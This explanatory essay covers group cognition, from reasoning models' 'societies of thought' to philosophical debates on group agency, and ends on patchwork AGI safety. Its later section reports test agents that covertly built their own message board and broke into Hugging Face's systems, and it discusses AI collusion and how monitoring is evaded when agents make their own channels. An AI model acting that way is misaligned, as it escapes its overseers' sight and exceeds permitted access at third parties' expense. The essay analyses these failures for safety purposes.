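Evans and colleagues believe that even a single AI model reasons as a group. Their main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The paper studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. These steps often read like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind.

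Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models, including close relatives of the two. They used another AI model to count conversational behaviours in the output. After allowing for length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary relative to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 more likely to shift perspective. These behaviours were more common on hard problems.

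To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers altered a smaller model's internal activity while it worked on arithmetic puzzles. Strengthening a pattern associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening other conversational patterns, picked at random, raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening non-conversational ones.

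In another experiment, researchers trained a small model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, but none for conversation. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent over 250 steps, and as it improved, its output contained more self-directed questions and more disagreement. The researchers trained some models on worked examples first. After 40 steps of reward training, a model first trained on dialogues got 38 percent right, and one first trained on monologues about the same problems got 28 percent.

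This advantage didn't always last. *A Closer Look at the “Societies of Thought” Paper*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the two versions of that model finished with almost the same accuracy. With a different model, the gap widened to 40 percent versus 18 percent. Dialogue seems to help small models learn faster, but the evidence that it helps them reach higher final accuracy is mixed.

It is also unclear whether the voices are more than a style of writing. The AI judge identified speakers fairly well in transcripts of human debates, attributing 82 percent of the words correctly with two speakers and 69 percent with four. The number of people in those transcripts was known, but a model's reasoning has no known number of speakers to check against. A judge asked to count the perspectives and rate their personalities will return numbers whether or not the reasoning contains anything like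 a group.

The review lists three explanations that fit the results. The model may have learned useful turns of phrase, it may contain something like separate reasoners, or it may combine several strategies in text that merely reads like a conversation. The surprise experiment fits the first explanation well. An "Oh!" or "Wait" may prompt the model to check its last step, and strengthening the pattern did sharply increase checking. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

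One model writes all the voices with the same weights, and each voice has access to everything the others have written. A bee swarm's knowledge is more spread out, because each scout knows about only one or two sites. The voices do interact to a limited extent, since an objection in the text changes what the model writes next. But the models could answer simple logic problems with almost no dialogue, which counts against the claim by Evans and colleagues that intelligence always involves different perspectives interacting.

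### Can design or training replace evolution?

The main objection to drawing wider lessons from brains and swarms is that they are not ordinary networks. Evolution has shaped both for millions of years. A colony that picks a bad nest may die in its first winter, so the colonies that survive tend to be those whose scouts follow good rules. The scouts also adjust to their circumstances. As the title of *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* states, bees in larger and smaller colonies react differently to stop signals. Brains also have dense, fast feedback, since a typical neuron has thousands of connections and signals take milliseconds. A network built for some other purpose, such as Clarke's telephone system, has not been shaped for thinking in any comparable way.

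The stop signals support this objection. If scouts butted every dancer equally, the swarm would have the same bees and could exchange as many signals, but it could not choose between two equally good sites. Useful organisation can depend on details that are unlikely to arise in a network by chance.

The bees also show that fast, dense feedback isn't always necessary. Each bee deals with only a few others at a time, a dancer may take half a minute to respond to stop signals, and a decision can take days. This is fast enough because a hollow tree lasts much longer than that.

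Tuning is harder to do without, but it doesn't have to come from evolution. Smith designed the rules of the Contract Net in advance. Selfridge planned to select demons by their usefulness, which is close to natural selection inside a program. Training set the weights in Rumelhart and McClelland's network. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 250 steps of rewarding a model for correct answers produced conversational behaviour that nobody had asked for, although the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. If organisation is what matters, it should make no difference whether evolution, an engineer or a training program supplied it.

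This reply is convincing about performance, but it doesn't apply to a network that nobody is tuning. Training needs a measure of success for the whole network and a way to change the parts when it fails. A honeybee colony has both, because it survives or dies as a unit and its descendants inherit its bees' behaviour. The computers on the internet have many owners, who adjust them for different purposes.

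Selfridge came to think that the measure of success was a problem. In 2006 he told Husbands that AI systems still lacked purposes of their own. He said that a program with the goal of winning games was "only the beginning" of caring about something, and that a mind needs many purposes at different levels that change with experience. The artificial networks in this section all took their goals from their designers.

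## Whether a group can have beliefs and aims of its own

Selfridge complained that AI systems had no purposes of their own. Every member of a court or a ship's crew already has beliefs and aims, and it is hard to say what else the group could have. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think such groups can be group agents, with beliefs and aims beyond those of their members. Others think the members and the links between them explain everything the group does.

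### How a navigation team finds its ship

Philosophers still use *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), a study of navigation, as a test case for group minds. The book grew out of a visit in November 1980, when the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins boarded a US Navy ship to study its engineers and spent most of a day on the navigation bridge as the ship headed to Seattle.

Near land, the navigation team has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Blomberg, in *Macrocognition*, a review of a 2013 book of that name by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, gives a simplified version of the routine:

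1. Two crew members each sight a landmark through a telescopic device called an alidade and read off its direction.
2. They report the directions by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log.
3. A plotter draws each direction as a line on the chart.
4. The point where the lines cross is the ship's position.

If a lighthouse is due north of the ship, for example, the ship must be somewhere on a line running south from the lighthouse. If a water tower is due east, the ship must also be on a line running west from the tower. One direction alone can't fix the position, and the plotter can't draw either line until someone else has taken a sighting.

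Hutchins described the routine as a single computation that people and instruments carry out together. Each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it", but in the right order the steps produce a position. He concluded that the whole system has cognitive properties that differ from those of the people in it. He accused cognitive scientists of a "category error" because they had watched people think with the help of tools and colleagues, then credited the whole ability to something inside the head. Looking back, he admitted that the book gave a "profoundly incomplete answer" to the question of how such abilities arise from interaction.

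The obvious objection is that the plotter, not the team, knows where the ship is. Huebner replies that the lines on the chart also have a function within the system. Some neurons represent a vertical edge because of how other parts of the brain use their output, and the crossed lines could represent the ship's position in the same way. Blomberg finds this fairly convincing but thinks it shows only that the team is a cognitive system in the sense that a bee colony is one, or the part of the brain that recognises faces. For the position to mean something to the team, as it does to the plotter, the team itself would have to respond to the standards that make a plot right or wrong. Blomberg would look for evidence of this in how the team deals with other people and groups.

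### Three judges and a contract

The navigation team combines facts that its members have no reason to dispute. Judges often disagree, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group has to handle disagreement in a special way to be consistent.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

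| | View of the contract | View of the defendant's actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Valid | Not a breach | Not liable |
| Judge 2 | Invalid | A breach | Not liable |
| Judge 3 | Valid | A breach | Liable |
| Majority | Valid | A breach | Not liable |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority votes contradict each other. A majority accepts that the contract was valid, and a majority accepts that the defendant breached it, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable. Any consistent ruling must go against a majority on at least one of these questions. If the court rejects either premise, it overrules the two judges who accept that premise. If it accepts both, it must find the defendant liable, which two judges think is wrong.

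One solution is for the judges to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The court then finds the defendant liable, although only Judge 3 agrees.

Such conflicts need not be rare. Three judges can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways. In 16 of these, majorities accept both premises, and in 6 of those 16, only one judge would find the defendant liable. Real judges hear the same evidence, so some combinations are more likely than others.

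List showed that no voting rule can always give consistent answers if it must work for any consistent set of individual views, count every member equally, and settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Voting on premises breaks the last requirement, because the court's answer on liability no longer depends on what the judges think about liability. In *How to Argue for Group Cognition*, an online exchange with Huebner, Theiner (2012) describes such procedures as actions that a group takes to get around the limits on its own rationality.

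For List and Pettit, an agent is anything that represents the world, has motivations, and combines the two to act. A group that keeps its judgments consistent and acts on them can therefore be an agent. In support, List argues that the best social science theories of how firms behave in markets treat firms as having beliefs and desires, and that people should provisionally accept that the things in their best theories exist. Rupert (2019) quotes and then criticises this argument in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*. List and Pettit also argue that the blame each member deserves sometimes seems to add up to too little for what the group did, and they think the group itself must be responsible for the rest.

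### Huebner's and Theiner's conditions

Huebner believes in group minds too, but the three judges fail his test. He rules out three kinds of group:

- groups that a few powerful or clever people use to achieve their own goals
- groups whose behaviour "bubbles up" from members following simple rules, as a traffic jam does
- groups whose members already have the same kind of ability as the group, when the group's processing is no more sophisticated than theirs

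The court belongs to the last kind, because any judge could count the votes on each premise and draw the conclusion. Huebner told Theiner that List and Pettit rely on a "thin functionalism" that makes it too easy for something to count as a belief.

Huebner looks instead for networks of specialised parts that pass results to one another and jointly control what the group does. He accepts Hutchins's navigation team. In *Macrocognition*, another review of the book, Wringe writes that Huebner also accepts particle-physics research at CERN, but not molecular biology research, which scientists organise differently. Huebner rejects the Manhattan Project because he thinks its structure served the goals of its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Wringe objects that outsiders who had to deal with the project might still have had good reason to treat it as an agent. On this view, people talk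 about beliefs and aims mainly to understand and deal with one another, so how the project got its goals matters less.

The navigation team may be a less clear case than Huebner thinks. Hutchins reports that novices start by taking sightings and move towards plotting on the chart as they gain skill, so an experienced plotter may be able to do every job on the team, though not all at once.

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, don't try to define thinking in general. They look for particular abilities, such as memory and problem solving, that depend on how a group is organised. Their test comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who listed four conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere sum of its parts:

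1. Swapping similar parts makes no difference.
2. Adding or removing parts changes the property only in proportion.
3. Taking the whole apart and putting it back together makes no difference.
4. The parts don't help or hinder one another.

The weight of a pile of bricks meets all four. The more of these conditions an ability fails, the more emergent it is.

A team that learns to assemble radios together fails at least the first three conditions. Its members specialise in different steps and learn who knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. Swapping two specialists causes mistakes, and losing one can be disastrous. Teams that train together also outperform teams of people who trained separately. But Theiner thinks that an established team may meet the fourth condition, because members who know their roles need to interact less. He says the same of the navigation team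 on a normal day, but it fails all four conditions when standard procedures break down and the crew has to reorganise on the spot.

In an experiment that Theiner discusses, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people separately and then gave them written summaries of who was good at what. These groups did as well as groups that had trained together. This suggests that the advantage of training together comes from what each member learns about the others. Theiner replies that the summaries replaced communication. That may be right, but individual members end up holding the knowledge with or without the summaries.

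### "We lifted a piano"

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind. His objection is to inferring one from the fact that a group solved a problem. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, points out that "we lifted a piano" can mean two things:

$$\text{separately:}\quad \forall x\,\exists e\,[\text{agent}(e,x)\land\text{lifting}(e)]$$

$$\text{together:}\quad \exists e\,\forall x\,[\text{agent}(e,x)\land\text{lifting}(e)]$$

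Here x stands for a member of the group and e for an event of lifting a piano. The first formula means that each person contributed to some lifting, not necessarily the same one, and the second means that everyone contributed to a single lifting. Neither formula includes an agent besides the members. Four people can lift a piano without forming a fifth agent, and Ludwig thinks that they can also solve a crossword without forming a fifth mind. They only need to contribute intentionally, under a shared plan.

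Theiner and colleagues rely on a different principle. They count something a group does as a cognitive process of the group if it would count as a cognitive process in someone's head. One of their examples is a game in which each player in a network tries to choose a colour that differs from their neighbours' colours. A person solving such a puzzle alone might need to plan and backtrack. Groups usually solve it, and do so faster when each player can see only the nearest neighbours.

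Ludwig answers that "the same process" is ambiguous. If it means only the same starting point and result, a machine that looked up stored answers would be thinking too. If it means the same steps in between as well, someone would first have to show that those steps are thinking, and imagining them inside a head doesn't show that. Suppose six players sit in a ring and end up with alternating red and blue. Someone looking at the whole ring could see that pattern at once, but the players can reach it one choice at a time without anyone thinking of it.

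Ludwig is even less persuaded by a case in which nobody is trying to solve a problem. People crossing a lawn tend to follow existing tracks, and over time they can wear a network of paths whose total length is close to the shortest possible. Theiner and colleagues describe this as solving a difficult mathematical problem. Ludwig replies that any network of paths would solve some problem. To solve a problem, a system has to represent it as a problem and try to solve it. Evolution can make similar behaviour useful, as it has in termites, which explains how a colony can seem intelligent without having a goal.

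A group's ability to do what no member could do alone doesn't settle the matter either. Ludwig imagines three people who work on a problem one after another. The first two each spend a lifetime on it, and the third finishes it. None could have solved it alone, but they were never alive at the same time, so it is hard to believe that they formed a single thinker.

These points are strong objections to inferring a group mind directly from the fact that a group solved a problem. They are weaker objections to Huebner, who starts from how a group's parts work together. Ludwig says little about Huebner's approach, except that it is "completely implausible" that the groups in these examples are organised like an individual who could solve the same problems.

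### Does a court's belief explain anything?

Robert Rupert, a philosopher of cognitive science, objects that group beliefs add nothing to explanations of what groups do. Suppose every judge on an appeal court votes to uphold a conviction, though none believes the defendant is guilty. One feels bound by precedent, and another fears a riot if the defendant goes free. The judges' individual reasons explain the decision, so Rupert sees no need to add that the court believes the defendant is guilty.

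The contract case seems to work the same way. The court finds the defendant liable because of the judges' views about the premises and their agreement to let the votes on the premises decide.

List and Pettit answer that a group's behaviour depends on its members in such complicated ways that people have "little chance" of dealing with it through the members alone. Rupert finds this puzzling, since List and Pettit's own procedures show whom to approach. A lobbyist who wants a different ruling in the contract case need only persuade Judge 1 that the contract was invalid. A majority would then hold that it was invalid, and the court would find the defendant not liable.

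A better reply is that many different sets of votes can give the court the same view. All 16 combinations of votes with majorities for both premises lead to the same ruling. Someone who knows that the court accepts both premises can predict the ruling without knowing how each judge voted. Theiner makes the related suggestion that the same event can have causes at more than one level.

Rupert can accept this and still deny that the court has a belief. As he points out, a group's weight can make a terrace collapse, and nobody thinks that weight is a mental state. A summary of the judges' votes can likewise be useful without being a mental state.

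### Would the argument also remove individual minds?

Huebner answers several objections to group minds by comparing a group's members to a person's neurons. If the court's belief is unnecessary because the judges' beliefs already explain its ruling, then the judges' own beliefs might be unnecessary too, since their neurons explain their votes. A complete account of the neurons in Judge 3's brain would explain how that judge votes, apparently leaving nothing for a belief about the contract to explain.

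Rupert replies that neurons don't have beliefs. Explaining a belief in terms of neurons connects two different kinds of property, mental and biological, and philosophers have well-known arguments against replacing one with the other. But a court's belief is supposed to be the same kind of thing as a judge's belief. An explanation in terms of the judges already includes beliefs, so the only question is whether it needs one more. List and Pettit could say that group beliefs are a different kind of thing, but they would then give up their surprising claim that groups have beliefs of the same kind as people do.

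This answers the objection about neurons, but it oddly implies that the court could more easily have a mind if the judges had none. If devices with no beliefs cast the same votes as the judges, the explanation would no longer include any beliefs, so a belief held by the court would not duplicate anything. Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, take the opposite view, that intelligent people can be the parts of an intelligent group.

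The comparison is harder to dismiss for parts of the mind that are larger than neurons. Many cognitive scientists say that the visual system's mechanisms for detecting edges and judging distance represent the world. If these mechanisms' representations were the same kind of thing as a person's beliefs, Rupert's argument might imply that the person has no beliefs after all. Rupert replies that most philosophers who distinguish a person's states from those of the person's subsystems think the two differ in kind. He himself thinks that cognitive science has no use for the distinction, and that a person's mind is little more than a collection of cooperating "demons", Selfridge's word for the parts of Pandemonium.

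Rupert therefore can't exclude groups just because they have no central thinker. The devices in the imaginary court would probably lack a mind because all they do is vote, but that objection is about what thinking requires.

### A mark of the cognitive

Philosophers use the term "mark of the cognitive" for a feature that separates thinking from everything else. In *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011), Rupert surveyed several proposed marks without settling on any, and concluded that much of the debate depends on finding one.

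One requirement, which his 2019 paper develops in detail, is that the parts of a thinking system should work together in many overlapping combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. To find out which parts belong to the system, Rupert would calculate how likely some mechanisms are to contribute to a task when others do. If a person uses shading to avoid an obstacle, for example, the mechanism that detects edges is almost certainly contributing too. Even four mechanisms and one task give 50 such probabilities. Mechanisms with high probabilities across many tasks belong to the system, whereas a special-purpose tool might have high probabilities for only one task.

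Rupert holds that the parts of a thinking system must work together, but that this is not sufficient, because the parts of many biological and chemical systems do too. A thinking system may also need representations, or particular states such as memories.

Most groups are not very flexible. The US Supreme Court issues decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. Each judge can also tell jokes or study for a medical exam. A person is more flexible than any single mechanism in the brain, while a group is usually less flexible than its members. Rupert suspects that such groups are copies of specialised skills, organised by intelligent people.

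Theiner thinks such tests are unfair, arguing in *Anthropocentric Bias in Theories of Group Cognition* that philosophers have assumed a group mind must be a mind in the same sense as a human one, with similar structure and behaviour.

Rupert accepts that groups might think in a different way from people, but he wants evidence that both are doing the same general kind of thing. He compares this to how physicists extend a simple model. For small swings, they can describe a pendulum with no friction by the first equation below, and add friction and an outside push to get the second:

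$$\ddot{x}+\omega^2x=0 \qquad\qquad \ddot{x}+2\gamma\dot{x}+\omega^2x=F(t)$$

Here x is the pendulum's displacement, ω sets how fast it swings, γ measures friction, and F(t) is the push at time t. Equations from this family describe many other things that swing or vibrate, which is good evidence that all of these things are oscillators. If scientists could adapt their models of human thought to groups in the same way, Rupert would take that as evidence for group cognition.

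Some similarities between groups and individual minds are already known. For example, Goldstone and Theiner discuss how honeybee swarms and groups of neurons both suppress rival options. Rupert doesn't think a few such similarities are enough, because cognitive science describes the human mind in enormous detail and most of that detail has no counterpart in a group.

### SETI@home, a court and a team of AI agents

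SETI@home is the easiest case, since none of these writers' criteria makes its network a group agent. Swapping two home computers of the same type made no difference, half as many computers did about half the work, and they exchanged nothing with one another, so their combined output meets all of Wimsatt's conditions for a mere sum. The network fails Huebner's criteria because it served a goal that the scientists set. It fails List and Pettit's because the home computers had no shared set of judgments to keep consistent. Ludwig could say that the volunteers and scientists searched the sky together, as people lift a piano together.

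List and Pettit, Rupert, and Huebner would disagree about the court. Suppose that a year after the contract ruling, another dispute depends on the same contract. Judge 2 still thinks the contract was invalid but follows the earlier ruling. The ruling now works somewhat like a belief, since it lasts, combines with other rulings and guides what the court does next. List and Pettit could call it the court's own view. Rupert would point to Judge 2's respect for precedent, which is a belief about what the court should do. Huebner would still object that one judge could do all the reasoning alone.

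How the court fares on Theiner's test depends on how its judges vote. If every judge votes on both premises, the judges can swap places without changing the result. If contract specialists decide whether the contract was valid and other judges decide whether there was a breach, swapping judges between the two groups can change the result. The court's aims are harder to identify than its beliefs, because the parties bring it their disputes and other people write most of the law.

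Suppose four AI agents maintain a large program. One reads bug reports, another searches the code, a third edits it and a fourth tests the changes. Each agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones and reads a shared file of notes. One agent writes in the file that a fault is in the login system. The agents act on this note for weeks, even after a fresh copy has replaced the agent that wrote it.

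The note is like the lines on the ship's chart, but the team depends on it even more, because the agents remember nothing else about earlier work. List and Pettit require more than a lasting note, though. If the agents attribute a problem to the login system on one page and to the database on another, and nothing in the team's routine compares the two pages, the team has no consistent view.

Huebner might accept that this team is more than a tool for its user, because the user sets the goal but leaves most of the reasoning to the agents. The agents' similarity is a bigger problem. If all four are copies of one language model with different instructions, any of them could do the others' jobs, so the team's abilities may be no more sophisticated than a single agent's. On Theiner's test, the agents can swap roles if they also swap instructions, but they do affect one another through the notes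 and the code.

The arguments against group minds also work differently here, because people disagree about whether an AI agent has beliefs and intentions at all. If it does, Rupert can say that each agent believes the note after reading it, so a team belief adds nothing. If it doesn't, a team belief would not duplicate anything, but its defenders would have to explain how four agents without beliefs produced one. On Ludwig's account, the agents fixed the program together if they have intentions. If they don't, he would probably say that the user fixed it with software. He similarly says that if university planners deliberately used the people walking across the lawn to create short paths, the planners solved the problem.

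Rupert's complaint about narrow AI is much less convincing now than in 2019, when he could cite Deep Blue, which played chess, and AlphaGo, which played Go. A single agent built on a current language model can write software, draft a contract and plan a journey. But this makes the group compare less favourably with the individual agent, because a team that only maintains one program is less flexible than any of its members.

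### What would change their minds?

Rupert says he would be more optimistic about group minds if scientists found that overlapping combinations of mechanisms are the only way to produce flexible behaviour, because finding the same structure in a group would then be evidence that it thinks. A group more flexible than its members would also remove one of his main objections. An AI team might be such a group if it could switch between many kinds of work that none of its agents could do alone.

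Ludwig would need evidence that the group itself represents a problem and tries to solve it, beyond what its members do. Useful results alone wouldn't persuade him, since the paths on the lawn are useful too. An AI team is easier to examine than a court because researchers can read its instructions, messages and notes. They could look for a goal that guides the team's work even though no agent or user has it. Ludwig could still ask whether the team represented that goal or only behaved as if it did.

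List's argument from social science would fail if economists could predict firms just as well from their employees, rules and connections, without treating the firms as having beliefs. List and Pettit's argument about responsibility would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on prediction.

Theiner compares groups that work together with "nominal" groups, made by pooling the results of people who worked separately. If pooled results always matched those of real groups, he would have no reason to say that groups have abilities that depend on their organisation. Even when real groups do better, Ludwig can explain the difference by what members learn from one another, so this test can more easily weaken Theiner's view than prove it.

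A different objection is that most groups are too short-lived to be thinking systems. *Group cognition*, a survey of the debate, notes that group cognition is often intermittent and depends on the setting. This objection is weaker against a court that lasts for decades than against four AI agents that stop working together when the program is finished.

Huebner asks for an account of how information enters a group, how the parts pass it on, and what each part does with it. He told Theiner that group minds seemed harder to establish the more he thought about them, and that explanations based on individuals usually win "where cognition is concerned". Theiner had moved the other way and come to see talk of minds, except talk of experience, more as a useful way to describe and predict behaviour. On that view, someone deciding whether to appeal the contract ruling can reasonably say that the court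 believes the contract was valid, while a lawyer trying to change the next ruling would do better to think about Judge 1.

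## The view that general AI may arise across many agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that it may first appear as "patchwork AGI", spread across many AI agents that each fall short of it. Most work on making AGI safe assumes instead that it will arrive as a single system built by one developer. A patchwork AGI would also differ from most of the groups Rupert has in mind. One reason he doubts that groups think is that most are less flexible than their members, but this network would be more flexible than any of its agents.

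The hypothesis is a claim about performance, so it could be true even if the network had no aims of its own. The paper suggests that such a network could also be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense.

### How general ability could appear in a network

The argument has five steps:

1. AI agents have uneven skills. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail at something easy.
2. Different agents are good at different things. Developers give them different tools and different scaffolding, the software around a model that guides how it approaches a task. Scaffolding that helps in one field can make an agent worse in others.
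3. Agents can pass tasks to whichever agent does them best, using shared communication standards such as Agent2Agent.
4. Specialists may be cheaper. Businesses often choose a model that is good enough over the best one, so there will be demand for specialists even if a stronger general system exists.
5. With enough specialists, the network could therefore cover the whole range of human tasks before any single agent does.

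Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and has Agent B search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and Agent A combines the results.

The network also has to send each task to the right place. Suppose three specialists each get 90 percent of tasks right in their own field and 30 percent elsewhere, while a general model gets 70 percent right everywhere. If a share q of the tasks reaches the right specialist, the network's success rate is

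$$0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.6q$$

With these invented numbers, the network beats the general model only if q is above two-thirds. Better routing could raise q above that threshold without any change to the agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator (the agent that hands out tasks), or gradually, as skills accumulate. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy skills from one another, much as nodes bid for tasks in the Contract Net.

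The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs such as physical work.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The oldest forerunner is the "global brain", the idea that people and their communication technology together form one intelligent network. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces it through H. G. Wells, who in 1938 proposed a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone as a "world brain", to the physicist Peter Russell, who coined the term "global brain" in 1982. In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) suggested that the internet might bring it about.

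Russell and Mayer-Kress, like the engineers in Clarke's telephone story, relied partly on the number of parts in a system. They thought a new level of organisation tends to appear at around 10 billion parts, which is not far above the world's population and was then a common estimate for the number of neurons in a brain. Heylighen dismisses this as "a coarse analogy", and the estimate for the brain was several times too low.

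Heylighen instead looked for a mechanism, and with a student, Johan Bollen, he designed software that would let the web learn from its users. If many people go from page A to page B and then to page C, the software strengthens those links and eventually adds a direct link from A to C. Heylighen also saw an obstacle that is missing from the numerical argument. Cooperative groups are hard to form because some members take the benefits without contributing. He thinks the web eases this problem, since people can share information without losing it, but he concludes that humanity is not yet a single organism.

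In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. A company or research community could grow into one by adding members or organising them better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, argues that a single mind running much faster could do anything such a group can do, with less communication. Ten people searching online for a fact will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. The guide accepts that groups often benefit from varied knowledge, but says a single fast system could have varied approaches too.

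The closest forerunner is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described "comprehensive AI services". Drexler pictured AI as a growing range of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translation. One of these tasks would be developing new services, so the range could keep expanding until it covered every task, including those beyond human ability, without requiring a general agent.

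*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) considers a group whose members are all generally intelligent and may start out identical. Drexler's network of services fits the patchwork hypothesis, but Ngo's network does not, because each of its members would already be an AGI.

### Why checking each agent is not enough

If AGI were one system, its developer could test it before release. But a network of agents from many companies might have no single developer or release date. Even if every agent had passed its own tests, nobody would have tested them together.

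AI systems that are safe individually can also cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. An audit of one such program would find that it sets prices to earn a profit, as its owner intended. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on the patchwork hypothesis and argue that AI agents can likewise gradually begin to collude while each pursues the goal it was given. Drexler was more optimistic, arguing that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

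A case from July 2026 supports the worry. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in cybersecurity tests and believed they were isolated from one another. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) recounts that the agents found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the tests were graded, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing one agent by itself could easily have missed this, because it would have had no other agents to message. The incident shows agents coordinating, but it isn't evidence for patchwork AGI because it doesn't show a network with broader abilities than its members.

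### A market with rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade services inside a sandbox, a digital environment with controlled connections to the outside world. Suppose the owner of Agent D, which runs code in the financial example, wants it to join:

1. The owner registers the agent under an identifier that nobody can forge, linked to the owner's legal identity.
2. Testers certify that the agent resists manipulation and that overseers can switch it off.
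3. The agent builds a reputation from its past work. Before a high-stakes task it also deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
4. A tamper-proof record stores its decisions, so that investigators can trace any harm back to its source.
5. A person checks its output before it affects anything outside the sandbox.

The market would also charge agents for harm to others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee because the duplicates make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly, as they do on stock exchanges. Monitors would map which agents work together and look for clusters that quickly become more capable. Outside the market, courts could hold a group of agents liable, just as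 they can a company, and insurers could charge more for risky agents.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a neural network. That holds only if the agents use the official channels, and OpenAI's agents made their own.

For the plan to work, agents would also have to do most of their important business inside the market. This is difficult because agents are valuable when they can affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do so is a possible way out of the market. Human checkers would have to keep up with a system that might overwhelm or manipulate them. Safety checks take time and money, so careless competitors would undercut certified agents unless customers paid more for certification. Whoever ran the market would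 have to stay honest, since a company or the agents themselves could try to take control of it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and describe many of the measures as undeveloped.

The proposed measures form four layers: market rules, minimum standards for agents, monitoring, and regulation. The combination is robust only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, all four miss one in 10,000. If the layers all miss the same events, that figure could be one in ten. Such shared failures are a serious problem if the agents, the AI overseers and the monitoring software are all built on the same few models.

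Pierucci and colleagues propose a related system of public rules that set out who may act, what others can observe and which actions bring penalties. They doubt that training can guarantee good goals, so they want to make good behaviour the most rewarding choice for an agent whatever its goals.

### Are today's agents specialists?

The second step of the argument is the easiest to attack, because single models have become much more general. Tomašev and colleagues support their claim that models have patchy skills with the finding that most models can't complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. That figure is out of date. In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A current general model with a search tool and permission to run code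 could also produce the financial report alone, doing the jobs of all four agents.

Franklin, one of the paper's authors, later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes specialisation as "often superficial" in today's groups of agents, which usually consist of a general model with different instructions. Such groups tend to gain from working in parallel rather than from dividing work by skill. The report leaves open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than their separate efforts would suggest.

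*Organizing Intelligence*, also from Google DeepMind, comes closest to a published critique, although it is about the future of firms and doesn't address the patchwork hypothesis directly. Imas and colleagues explain with a simple model why copies may add little. Each worker has a score for coding, y₁, and one for writing, y₂. A team's competence depends on its members' average scores:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

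The formula penalises a weakness in either skill. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. Together they average 5 at each skill, which gives a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both beats either person alone but loses to the pair, and adding copies doesn't help because their average is still 3 at each.

But the model also shows how a group of copies could become powerful without specialists. Coordination has its own score, c, and in the paper's example the output per worker is highest in a team of

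$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

members. With c at 0.75, the best size is six. At 0.95 it is 34, and once c reaches 1, larger teams always produce more per member. Imas and colleagues think AI agents might get there because copies can share their complete working notes and don't have careers of their own to protect. They stress that these are scenarios and not forecasts. For now, they consider AI models fairly poor at coordinating, and they cite an estimate by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI.

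Even models trained as specialists may not be better in their own fields. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a physics model and a chemistry model built from the same base. The general model did better in every area of science tested, with the clearest lead in physics and chemistry.

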